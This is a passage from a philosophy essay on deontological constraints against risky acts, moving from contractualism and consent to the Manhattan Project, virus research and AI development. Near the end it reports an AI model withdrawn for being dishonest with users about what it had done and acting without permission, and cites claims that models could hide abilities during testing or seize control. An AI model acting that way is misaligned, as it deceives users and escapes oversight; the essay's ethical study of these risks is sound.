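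Steuwer suggests a different version of the ex ante view, on which it matters whether the facts already settle who will die, even if nobody knows who that is. In a case he takes from Michael Otsuka, a government can avert a disaster only by causing a known man in Florida to lose his leg or by releasing dust over California. The dust will kill the one person among 40 million Californians who has a certain genetic predisposition. That person already exists and is certain to die if the government releases the dust, so Steuwer counts their complaint at full strength. In another version, a roulette wheel in the sky picks the victim afterwards. Nobody then has a complaint against more than a one-in-40-million risk, and Steuwer thinks the government may spin the wheel.

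This solves the problem of the envelope, since the people on the list have a full complaint whether or not anyone reads the list. But it also makes the lottery machine much harder to justify if the machine kills people with a particular gene than if it draws numbers after the staff press the button. Yet bystanders who know nothing about their genes have little reason to prefer the draw.

An ex post contractualist can count the victims without knowing their names, but needs a way to handle uncertain outcomes. Steuwer describes a method that ranks the people in each outcome from worst off to best off, then discounts the complaint of "the worst-off person" by the chance that even that person will be unharmed, and so on down the list. For the lottery machine, the first 100,000 places on this list carry a complaint against certain death, and the other 900,000 carry none. For the original machine,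 all one million places carry a complaint against a 0.1 chance of death. The complaints add up to the same total, but contractualists look for the strongest one. The lottery machine's victims have a complaint slightly stronger than any patient's, so the staff may not start it. They may still start the original machine, unless being killed counts for much more than not being saved.

For the original machine, this list is also the same as the ex ante list. The machine kills either everybody or nobody, so whoever turns out to be worst off has the same chance of dying as any named bystander. The dispute between ex ante contractualists and ex post contractualists who discount in this way therefore makes no difference to a threat that strikes everyone together.

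Other ex post contractualists do not discount complaints at all for the improbability of the harm. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, uses a theory on which a possible victim's complaint is "I will die", however unlikely that is. Such a theory gives no reason to treat the original machine more leniently than the lottery machine, but it is extremely restrictive. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a new flight path that would save many travellers time but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If the islander's complaint counts as a complaint against death, no amount of convenience could justify the route.

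Barbara Fried, one of the critics who find ex post views too restrictive, also points out in a passage Rüger quotes that no real act is certain beforehand to harm anyone. This is a problem for contractualists who object to the lottery machine because its deaths are guaranteed. A real lottery machine might jam once in a thousand uses, so no death would be guaranteed, but hardly anyone would find starting it more acceptable. Discounting avoids this problem because it reduces the victims' complaints only from 1 to 0.999.

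### Identified and statistical victims

People often do more to save an identified victim than a statistical victim, someone who will die but whom nobody can yet identify. Frick thinks this can be justified. In his example, a miner, Jones, is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Making the mine safer would save two lives in expectation, but Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and so has a stronger claim to help than any of the other miners.

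Frick thinks ex post contractualists have to let Jones die, since they must treat two statistical deaths like two known ones. Rüger replies that they can take account of the uncertainty. The safety measures have only about a 27% chance of saving exactly two miners, and about a 60% chance of saving at least two. Frick also admits that his own view goes too far if the money would save an expected twenty of a thousand other miners. At some point he would let Jones die because of the much greater loss of life, and he accepts that this reason comes from outside contractualism. He could give the same reason against killing 100,000 bystanders for one patient, but then the total number of deaths would explain what contractualism was supposed to explain.

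Zameska gives a different reason to favour identified victims. Suppose an agent must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person in front of him, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Both acts have the same chance of killing someone, but Zameska thinks the agent should destroy the box, because contractualists owe a justification only to actual people and the box may be empty. Zameska admits that this reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it might contain a hundred people, and treats that as a general problem for contractualism.

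None of this settles which of the laboratory's machines is worse. The bystanders certainly exist in both cases, so Zameska's reason doesn't apply. With the original machine, the staff could name everyone who will die if it fails, but they don't expect it to fail. With the lottery machine, they know that people will die but not who. In an ordinary murder, the killer knows both that someone will die and who it will be, which may be why intuitions about murder help so little here.

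### Is each person's risk all that matters?

Some deontologists hope to limit the constraint by considering potential victims one at a time. Aboodi and his co-authors, for example, require moral certainty about each person. Huemer tests such views with a soldier, Joe, who has three ways to end a just war. Each would save many times more lives than it took. Suppose nobody may impose more than a 10% risk of wrongful death on anyone, whatever the benefits.

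| What Joe can do | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people in it, who have a 10% chance of all being non-combatants | 10% | 50 |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it | 10% | 1,000,000 |

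The limit forbids only shooting the brother, so if Joe had to choose between that and destroying a random city, he would have to destroy the city. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because the computer can choose from more cities, which lowers each person's risk. Replacing the limit with a rule that minimises the strongest individual complaint doesn't help either, since a 10% risk is still smaller than a 10.1% risk.

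Huemer's building has the same structure as the original machine, and his cities the same structure as the lottery machine. The example shows that a theory cannot ignore how many people will die just because each of them had a fairly good chance of surviving. It does not show that the lottery machine is worse than the original one. A defender could add a limit on the chance that anyone dies, but that would bring back the problem of the courts that have to close after a thousand convictions.

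Tenenbaum uses his virus example to make the same point with much smaller risks. The drive to buy running shoes shortens each person's expected life of eighty years by about a third of a second, and new shoes could easily be worth more than that to the driver. Tenenbaum thinks the drive is forbidden, and also that nobody may turn a trolley away from one person if doing so would release the virus. If that's right, spreading the risk of a death over everyone in the world does nothing to excuse causing it.

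### Threats that strike everyone together

If the number of victims in a lottery is fixed, adding people can make each person's risk as small as one likes. If the lottery machine drew its 100,000 victims from a billion people, each would face a risk of only one in 10,000. But if the original machine threatened a billion people instead of a million, each would still face a 0.1 chance of death, because each person's risk is the probability of the catastrophe. That risk is trivial only if the probability of the catastrophe is trivial.

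Views based only on individual risk are therefore much stricter about shared threats than about lotteries. If the limit is a one-in-10,000 risk to any person, for example, the chance of killing everybody may not exceed one in 10,000. But the limit does not tighten as more people are threatened, so these views treat a one-in-20,000 chance of killing one person the same as a one-in-20,000 chance of killing all of humanity.

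Curran raises this in a case about charity. A philanthropist can either save ten patients with near certainty or fund research on AI security that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that kills all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. If the risks were independent, about 50 more people would survive because of it. But the catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so 50 deaths is not a possible outcome. Curran concludes that both ex ante and discounting ex post theories would favour saving the ten patients, and accepts that some readers will take this as a reason to reject those theories.

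The same reasoning applies to people who create risks. Someone who exposes a country of 100 million people to a one-in-two-million chance of destruction faces 100 million very weak complaints, while someone who will certainly kill 50 random people faces 50 complaints at full strength. A contractualist who discounts ex post complaints would object far more to the second person, although the expected death toll is the same. This is defensible if what matters is being able to say "I almost certainly won't kill anyone", but it ignores what happens if the catastrophe occurs.

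Some contractualists add weaker complaints together if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest one. Curran tests relevance by asking whether a person may refuse to bear the smaller burden when bearing it would spare someone else the larger one. Nobody may let a child choke to avoid the tiny risk of crossing a road. But people may surely refuse to take a 0.1 chance of death to save a stranger, so the bystanders' complaints would be added together. This prevents the laboratory from killing 100,000 people for one patient, though with two million patients the comparison is eighteen to one again. If each bystander's risk of death were one in two million, their complaints would not count, however many people were in danger.

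Shared threats also make it harder to justify risky activities partly by offering compensation, as people often do. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of a permitted risk are owed anything. If a threat covers the whole population, there may be nobody left to pay or receive compensation.

Of the four views of the constraint, the Intention view and the Combined view treat the two machines alike, because nobody intends the deaths in either case. On Anscombe's suggestion about the explorers in the cave, however, starting the lottery machine would be murder, since its deaths are certain. The Act view is stricter about the lottery machine than about the original. Even an absolutist who applies the constraint only to certain killings would have to forbid starting the lottery machine, while the original machine has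 a 0.9 chance of not breaching the constraint.

On the Endangerment view, the shared threat is easier to condemn. If a lottery machine drew its victims from the whole world, the staff could at least argue that they had not put any particular person in serious danger, and Tenenbaum would have to explain why that did not excuse them. The staff of the original machine cannot argue this, because every bystander faces a one-in-ten chance of death, however many others face it too.

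## Can a good end, or consent, justify the risk?

Even if starting the machine breaches the constraint, saving two million lives might justify the breach. The laboratory might also avoid the breach if the people in danger agreed to the risk, since consent can make many otherwise wrong acts permissible.

### How a constraint gives way

Michael Moore, who defends the Combined view, is also a moderate. His co-author Larry Alexander writes in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that Moore thinks once enough lives are at stake, killing or torturing an innocent person to save them becomes permissible, and perhaps mandatory.

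Moore compared a constraint to a dam, an image he credited to Joseph Raz. The rising water does no damage until it reaches the top and spills over. Cook, another defender of moderate deontology, takes this to mean that bad consequences always count towards the threshold, but that letting them happen isn't wrong until they pass it.

Even Nozick, whose account of rights sounds absolute, left open in a footnote whether people may violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for failing to explain why rights should take priority in every other case.

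Alexander thinks that adding thresholds to deontology is arbitrary, a device for escaping counterexamples. Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, develops this charge with an example in which terrorists will kill their hostages unless someone murders an innocent person. Most moderates think the murder would be wrong if there were one hostage and permissible if there were 400, in a hijacked plane, so it must become permissible at some number in between. Suppose that number is 27. Nothing about the twenty-seventh hostage seems to explain why a murder that would be wrong to save 26 people is permissible to save 27.

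Some people reply that a wise person would judge where the line falls, but Ellis answers that judgement needs a basis. Others say that there is a correct number and nobody knows it. Ellis compares this with the belief that a foetus becomes a person at one exact moment. He thinks that belief is false but makes sense, because there may be undiscovered facts about persons. In the hostage case there is nothing left to discover, since everyone already knows how many will die.

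He traces the difficulty to a mismatch between two kinds of reason. If murder is wrong in itself, it is unclear how any amount of good could outweigh it. A driver, by contrast, may break the speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. Nobody can say exactly how serious an emergency must be to justify speeding, but speed limits and the trip to hospital are both meant to protect life, so people who disagree about such a case at least know what they should be comparing.

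*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) replies that moderates don't need to add a threshold to their theory, because the more stringent obligation always wins. The duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save two people, and the duty to save a million may be more stringent than the duty not to kill. This makes thresholds look much less ad hoc, since a deontologist already has to compare the two duties to explain why nobody may kill one person to save two. But moderates still have to explain what makes one obligation more stringent than another without appealing to which one wins.

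Alexander also objects that people apparently become resources for others once the threshold is reached, though they weren't before. Cook answers that breaking a constraint remains wrong in one respect even when it is the right thing to do overall. Someone who kills to prevent a catastrophe should therefore feel some regret, and perhaps make reparations. This reply makes the change at the threshold less abrupt, but it doesn't help determine where the threshold lies.

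A moderate can reasonably say that the line is vague, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. That may be good enough in the hostage case, because most people are confident about both ends of the range. It helps the laboratory little, because running the machine is permissible if one killing weighs as much as ten saved lives and impermissible if it weighs as much as a thousand, and both figures fall within the range that moderates leave vague.

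### When mass death lies on both sides

Philosophers usually explain thresholds with cases in which killing one person would save many. In the laboratory case, many people could be killed and many could be saved, so it matters exactly what the threshold measures.

Suppose the threshold is a fixed total of a thousand lives. The two million patients are far above it, so on the standard account consequentialism applies and the staff would be allowed to start the machine. But they would also be allowed to kill 1.9 million bystanders, on purpose and for certain, to save the two million patients, which hardly any moderate would accept.

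The threshold might instead be a ratio, such as a thousand lives saved for each person killed. Killing a million people for certain would then require saving a billion, and killing ten million would require saving ten billion, which is more than everyone alive. The constraint would therefore be absolute in practice for the largest killings. A moderate could let the ratio fall as the numbers rise, but would then have to explain why killing the millionth victim needs less justification than killing the first.

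Alexander and Moore also ask how people should reason past the threshold. They might count every death equally or keep giving extra weight to the deaths they cause. For the laboratory the second method is clearly better, since the bystanders don't lose their special claim because the disease is terrible. Alexander and Moore warn that a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong may give exactly the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that adds weight to a person's own acts. A moderate can probably accept this, because two theories can require the same action but differ on whether the bystanders have a complaint.

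Nozick's exception is also harder to apply here. Two million deaths from disease would be a catastrophic horror, but so would a million deaths from the machine, and the laboratory would have caused them. Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972) describes how someone who feels the force of both absolutist and utilitarian reasons may find that every option in a crisis seems unacceptable, including doing nothing. Nagel thought people should keep to absolutist restrictions unless the case for breaking them was overwhelming and extremely certain. The machine might do enormous good, but a 0.9 chance of that good is not extreme certainty.

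Bernard Williams went further and held that such situations are beyond morality, and that people in them just act. That may be true of someone with seconds to decide, but the laboratory's staff have worked out the probabilities and can discuss them, so they need reasons for pressing the button or leaving it alone.

### Three kinds of good end

The machine would prevent deaths, which deontologists usually treat as the best reason for breaching a constraint. Alexander describes Moore as holding that good consequences can override a constraint especially when they avert horrors rather than make people quite well off. One explanation is that each patient stands to lose as much as each bystander. A patient therefore has a claim on the staff comparable with a bystander's, even if being killed counts for more than not being saved.

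Suppose that instead of curing anyone, the machine had a 0.9 chance of making a billion people $10,000 richer each, with the same danger to the bystanders. The expected gain would be $9 trillion, or $90 million for each expected death. A consequentialist might find this worthwhile, but most deontologists would not, because nobody gains anything comparable to what a dead bystander loses. Simons (2008) quotes the legal scholar Gregory Keating making the same point about the disappointed viewers in Scanlon's World Cup example.

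There are cases in between. A machine that cured blindness or gave everybody ten more healthy years would greatly benefit each living person it helped. A deontologist who compares claims person by person can give such benefits some weight in justifying a risk of killing, but require many more of them than of saved lives.

Creating a better future is different again, because most of the people who would enjoy it may never exist. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be 10¹⁶ future humans on this planet. If these possible people count fully, a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance that they come to exist is worth ten billion lives in expectation. A strict moderate who thinks each killing requires a thousand saved lives would require a billion to justify killing a million people for certain. The tiny improvement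 is worth ten times that, so this moderate would have to approve of the massacre to achieve it.

A deontologist has a principled way to resist this. If the better future never happens, the people who would have lived in it never exist, so they lose nothing and have no complaint to weigh against the bystanders'. This reply doesn't apply to people who will be born whatever the laboratory does. Saving one of them from the disease prevents a death and should count as such, even if that person is born next century.

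The drawback of leaving possible people out is that the fact that they would never exist can't then count against a gamble that might end humanity. Häggström has some sympathy with the view that the far future matters enormously, but he now thinks appealing to it is an impractical detour in arguing about the dangers of AI, because the people already alive have so much to lose.

### When the people at risk are the people who would be saved

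So far the patients would gain and the bystanders would bear the danger. Suppose instead that there are no bystanders. Two million people will die of the disease unless the machine starts, and it has a 0.9 chance of saving them all and a 0.1 chance of killing them all. Starting it raises each person's chance of living from 0 to 0.9.

Most of the objections to the original machine no longer apply. Nozick objected to sacrificing some people for others, but here the same people face the danger and stand to gain. Compared with the staff doing nothing, the worst the machine can do to anyone is kill them sooner than the disease would have. If the disease would take a year to kill them, they lose at most that year.

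The different views of the constraint also come closer to agreeing in this case. If the machine fails, it only hastens deaths that were coming anyway, and some defenders of the Act view don't count this as causing them. (The patients would have to be close to death for this to be convincing, since everyone dies eventually.) On the Endangerment view, it would be odd to say the staff endanger people whose danger they have greatly reduced. The parent who throws a child from a burning building is a good model for this case, though a poor one for the original laboratory.

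One could support starting the machine with what Kowalczyk calls Ex-Ante Pareto, the principle that people should not choose an option if another available option gives everyone affected better prospects. Everyone's prospects are worse if the machine stays off, so the principle implies that the staff should start it. But the principle has other consequences that many deontologists dislike.

Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, examines attempts to combine constraints with the idea of acting in everyone's interest. *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the case behind the title, in which three people are shut in suitcases, one above a trolley track and two on it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the upper suitcase off would kill the person inside and save the other two. This would lower each person's risk of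 death from 2/3 to 1/3, so all three have reason to want it. The push is also very similar to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley.

Kowalczyk argues that deontologists who approve of the push run into serious problems when they make several decisions over time. Suppose someone offers to open the suitcases first. Once everyone can see who is in the upper one, the push is no longer in that person's interest, so these deontologists could not push, whoever it is. All three people therefore have reason beforehand to want the suitcases to stay shut. Kowalczyk concludes that we must choose between commonsense deontology and a more consequentialist morality, and recommends the second.

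The machine that endangers only its patients avoids this problem because it either saves them all or kills them all. Nothing the staff could learn about it would set one patient's interests against another's, so a deontologist can approve of starting it without approving of the push.

The case depends on the patients being certain to die otherwise. If the disease had only a 0.5 chance of killing everyone, the machine would still raise each person's chance of living from 0.5 to 0.9. But there would also be a 0.05 chance that it killed two million people who would have survived without it. The staff could not then say that the worst outcome would merely bring deaths forward.

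Some arguments for taking risks with AI resemble this weaker case. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of human extinction for continued AI development, a limit Aaronson calls his Faust parameter. Aaronson's reason was that AI might save people from the many other things that threaten humanity. Even if a successful AI removed every other threat, taking a 2% risk would improve humanity's chances of survival only if those threats had more than a 2% chance of destroying it. Aaronson treats the limit as a matter of individual judgement, but everyone would bear the same risk, including people who would have set a much lower limit.

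### What surgeons may do

Surgeons often face a smaller version of the same gamble. Suppose a patient will die without an operation that has a 0.9 chance of saving her and a 0.1 chance of killing her. If she understands the odds and agrees, the surgeon may operate, and does not wrong her even if she dies. If she is unconscious and nobody knows her wishes, the surgeon should still operate, because the best guess is that she would want it.

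If the patient is competent and refuses, the surgeon may not operate, even though the odds are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Many people think doctors should honour the refusal, and the law requires it, even when it endangers the patient's health. So improving someone's prospects does not always justify doing something dangerous to them.

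The separateness of persons can't explain this, because operating on a patient against her will doesn't sacrifice her for anybody else. Nozick noted that arguments against sacrificing one person to benefit another don't rule out forcing people to do what is good for them. To protect the patient who refuses, a theory of rights has to protect her choices as well as her welfare.

This gives the laboratory a reason to ask its patients first, even before starting the machine that endangers nobody else. The staff can rely on what the patients would have said only if there is no way to ask them. If a patient refuses, the staff can't substitute the answer a more sensible patient would have given.

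The bystanders in the original case are more like subjects in a medical experiment, because the benefit would go to others. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the Nuremberg Code, written in response to cruel Nazi experiments, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Sometimes researchers can't develop a useful drug because nobody will volunteer to test it. Most people accept this and don't conclude that researchers may conscript someone.

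### Consent when everyone shares one decision

A surgeon can operate on only the patients who agree, but the laboratory staff can't always separate patients in this way. Suppose 1,999,999 of the two million patients want the staff to start the machine, and one refuses but can't be moved out of range. When a surgeon honours a refusal, only the person who refused dies. Here, everyone else would die, so it seems wrong to give one refusal the same force. The patient who refused would still have a complaint, of the kind that Cook thinks remains when a constraint is overridden.

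In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) notes that medicine typically involves one patient at a time, and calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology. Sven Ove Hansson argued that this difference makes informed consent the wrong model for large projects. Informed consent includes a right to opt out, and people who live near a dam or a chemical plant can't opt out of its risks unless each of them can stop the project.

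Giving everyone a veto would stop nearly every project. If each of a million people independently had a 99.999% chance of agreeing to a project, the chance that all of them would agree would be about one in 22,000. Even a project that everyone liked could fail because one person demanded a fortune for signing. Häggström adds that such a rule would have halted the technological progress that made people richer. But under any weaker rule, some people bear a risk they never accepted.

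Nozick proposed a compromise for less serious intrusions, in which someone may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without consent if they pay full compensation. This could work for noise or dust. But he thought consent was necessary where compensation is impossible, as it is for a person's death. His compromise therefore permits many ordinary projects, but it doesn't justify the laboratory's project if the machine kills people.

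Another approach appeals to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if someone asked them and they thought it through. This gives the right answer for the unconscious patient, and it supports the machine that endangers only those it might save. It also rules out the original machine, because the bystanders would gain nothing from agreeing. But hypothetical consent is a way of describing people's interests, so it adds little to the claim that a gamble is good for them. A passenger who would have agreed to a dangerous shortcut has not agreed to it. Nozick dismissed tacit consent as worthless, and a developer cannot treat silence as agreement or a public warning as a request for permission.

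Häggström concludes that individual informed consent is unsuited to projects that affect whole societies, but that AI companies still need democratic consent. He thinks this would take elections in which the risks of AI were central to the campaign and voters understood them. Hansson objected that asking for consent invites the public to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should be helping to develop the alternatives. This suggests that a vote should also come early enough for people to influence the plan.

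Democratic consent justifies some gambles much better than others. If the three million people in the original machine case voted, the patients would outnumber the bystanders two to one and could win without a single bystander's support. The five patients in Transplant could likewise outvote the young man whose organs they need, but a majority has no more right than a surgeon to volunteer someone else's body.

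A vote carries more authority when everyone faces the same danger and hopes for the same benefit, because those who vote for the risk also accept it for themselves. Those who vote against it have not consented, though they have had a say. But if a machine endangered the whole world, the voters in one country who approved it would be deciding for billions of foreigners who had no vote, as well as for their own children.

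## Is building a potentially catastrophic technology a breach of the constraint?

In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, tested its first bomb in the New Mexico desert. Some of its physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Foreigners and most Americans had no say in whether to run that risk. According to William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI race*, even Congress knew very little about the project.

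### Setting fire to the air

The fear about this test, called Trinity, was that nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse and that the heat would make more of them fuse. The physicists calculated that, at any temperature, the air would lose more energy as radiation than the fusion would release, so the reaction would probably die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a report dated 1946, a year after the test. Häggström points to its last sentence, in which they admitted that the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

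Accounts differ about how safe the project's leaders thought the test was. The physicist Arthur Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck, in an interview she published in 1959, that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. The world had about 2.3 billion people at the time of the test, so Compton's limit would have allowed about 7,000 deaths in expectation. Hans Bethe, who made some of the early calculations, later insisted that there had never been any chance of disaster. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that a chance of one in 1,000 would probably have been too high. He could accept the actual test because he thinks the evidence for its safety was overwhelming.

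The 0.1 in the machine case might describe a random process, but none of these numbers does. Whether air can burn in this way is a fixed fact, and physicists now know that it can't. A chance of three in a million could only have measured how likely the physicists were to have missed something, which is very hard to estimate. When a calculation implies that a disaster is almost impossible, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is usually much higher than the calculated chance of the disaster.

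On the Intention view and the Combined view, the risk of igniting the atmosphere didn't make the test a breach of the constraint, because nobody wanted that to happen. Anscombe would have objected to the bomb's purpose, since the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later. On the Act view, the risk doesn't count against the physicists, because they didn't kill anyone by igniting the atmosphere.

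On the Endangerment view, the answer depends on what they knew. If Bethe was right, they knew the air would not burn, so they endangered nobody in this way. If they knew only that the chance was below three in a million, each person on Earth faced about the same risk as on a car journey of several hundred miles. That risk would be trivial for one traveller, but defenders of the view still have to decide whether it is trivial when everyone alive faces it at once.

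### Making viruses more dangerous

Medical research has produced a similar dispute over a much more familiar risk. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic.

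Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger in 2014. They started from the rate at which workers in high-security American laboratories had caught the germs they studied, about one infection per 500 laboratory-years. They multiplied this by the chance that a single infection would spread widely. On their estimate, one laboratory working on such a virus for one year had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, and the expected death toll was between 2,000 and 1.4 million.

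Fouchier replied the next year that these averages didn't apply to his laboratory, which vaccinated its staff and kept antiviral drugs ready, among other precautions. Allowing for these, he estimated that an outbreak would occur less than once in 33 billion years, a rate more than three million times lower than the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby. His objection to the averages was reasonable, but reaching a figure that low requires multiplying the effects of many precautions together as though they fail independently. A worker who ignores a fever and goes home could defeat several of them at once.

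A risk threshold is little help when informed people disagree about the risk by a factor of millions. Even on the pessimistic estimate, one laboratory's work for a year falls far below a limit of 0.10. But on the same estimate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic. No single laboratory carries out that series, so each is harder to hold responsible for it than a laboratory that planned to start ten machines would be. A government that funds them all, though, does choose the series. The American government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and allowed them again in 2017 under a special review.

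Lipsitch and Alison Galvani also argued that safer research could provide most of the benefits. If they are right, this is a better objection than any based on the estimates. Double effect requires people to look for less harmful alternatives, and on the Endangerment view it is hard to justify endangering the public for a good that could be achieved without doing so. The objection would count against the experiments even if the risk were fairly low.

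### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström compares Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge as it begins to lift for a ship. The driver is carrying a passenger and the passenger's two closest family members. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people, and no sane passenger would agree to it. In August 2025, Altman was about to release an AI model called GPT-5. The release was meant to give millions of people a useful product, but Häggström thought such a model might try to seize control of the world, or even kill everyone.

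Häggström admits that the cases differ. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI disaster, and much more is at stake on both sides. The driver also asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

This claim about the stakes is doubtful. A 1% chance of death takes nearly five months of expected life from someone with forty years left, so even a consequentialist would reject that risk to save five minutes. If the car were taking a dying child to hospital, the passengers might reasonably accept it. The taxi case therefore doesn't test whether there is a constraint on endangering people. It shows only that people shouldn't take large risks for tiny gains, and AI developers don't think their gains are tiny.

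Häggström argues that the danger is serious because machines far better than people at the skills needed to gain power are possible and may arrive soon. Unless developers manage to give them aims that suit human beings, they may pursue quite different ones. He doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing a street might set off a chain of events that ends in a world war, as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo did in 1914. He wouldn't object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. At one in a million, the expected death toll is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't call that risk forbidden based on this figure alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

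Aaronson's limit of 2% lies between these extremes. Häggström doesn't give a figure, but he says the limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he thinks is well over 10%. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to one model at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every model that OpenAI's competitors release. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 50% after 35 releases.

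This objection applies to a company that uses Aaronson's 2% for its next product, but not to Aaronson, who meant the figure to cover continued AI development as a whole. For the total risk of 35 releases to stay within 2%, each release could have at most about a one-in-1,700 chance of disaster.

The risks may not be independent, though. Suppose all the models are safe if a widely used training method works and dangerous if it doesn't, with a 2% chance that it doesn't. Then 35 releases are hardly more dangerous than one. But each generation of models is more capable than the last, so the harmlessness of earlier models is limited evidence that later ones will be safe. Trinity was different, because surviving it was excellent evidence about the next bomb of the same kind.

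Since nobody can calculate the risk, Häggström thinks developers should have to show that it is small before they release anything. He argues that their tests can't show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model could hide its abilities during testing. Testing also requires running the model, which may already be dangerous. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts the first point, saying that the company can't put a model in every possible environment and so relies on proxies. It also describes a recent study in which models that scored better on a test tended to behave better in actual use, so the tests provide some evidence.

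### What developers can say for themselves

Developers can answer Häggström with the doctrine of double effect. They don't want anyone to die, and their plans don't depend on anyone's death. They also hope for the kind of good that deontologists take most seriously. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later.

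The developers also take precautions that set back their own work. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 and then cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company said it cancelled the release because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

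Amodei also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and restrain AI systems. He believes that the right choices can make it very small, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His argument applies to the machine case as well.

AI developers can improve their odds and the laboratory's staff can't, which makes the developers' position harder to defend in one way. The staff have to gamble now or let the patients die, while a developer who could reduce the risk by waiting has to justify not waiting. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of killing everyone from 2% to 1%. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save 80 million lives in expectation. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so it would be worth waiting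 even if the finished AI would have prevented all of those deaths.

Amodei accepts much of this. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, and he wants the whole industry to slow down. He still opposes stopping, partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he believes this.

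### Whose probability counts

The strength of the developers' reply depends on the size of the risk, and even the people who build AI disagree about that. Amodei put it at 10% to 25% in 2023, according to Häggström. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that in September 2026, days before Amodei's first essay on slowing down, researchers at his company warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Other people in the field think the danger is imaginary. If the constraint covers serious risks, someone's estimate has to determine which risks are serious.

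*Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, a 2026 forum post, argues for judging whether someone breaches a constraint by that person's own estimate of the risk. It responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had described a disagreement among people worried about AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible company win the race, others want to halt the race, and each side suspects the other of breaching a constraint. If one company's product is 80% likely to be disastrous and a rival's is 90% likely to be, supporting the first company may do some good, but it also looks like endorsing evil. Alexander mentioned a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they could get away with being only 90% as brutal as their average colleague.

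The post's author thinks that supporters of an AI company breach a constraint only if they believe the company has a fairly high chance of causing great harm. It isn't enough that the company really has such a chance. They don't also have to believe that supporting it is forbidden. Critics who think the supporters have underestimated the danger should say so, instead of accusing them of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share the critics' beliefs. Without the condition about belief, the author thinks, the supposed constraint is just consequentialism.

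That last claim goes too far. The Act view depends on what actually happens, but it isn't consequentialist, because it forbids killing one person to save five. The author also treats believing that a company may cause harm as a kind of intent, but an employee can believe that his company might kill everyone without intending it to. The rule in the post condemns people who knowingly take part in something dangerous, so it is closer to the Endangerment view than to the Intention view.

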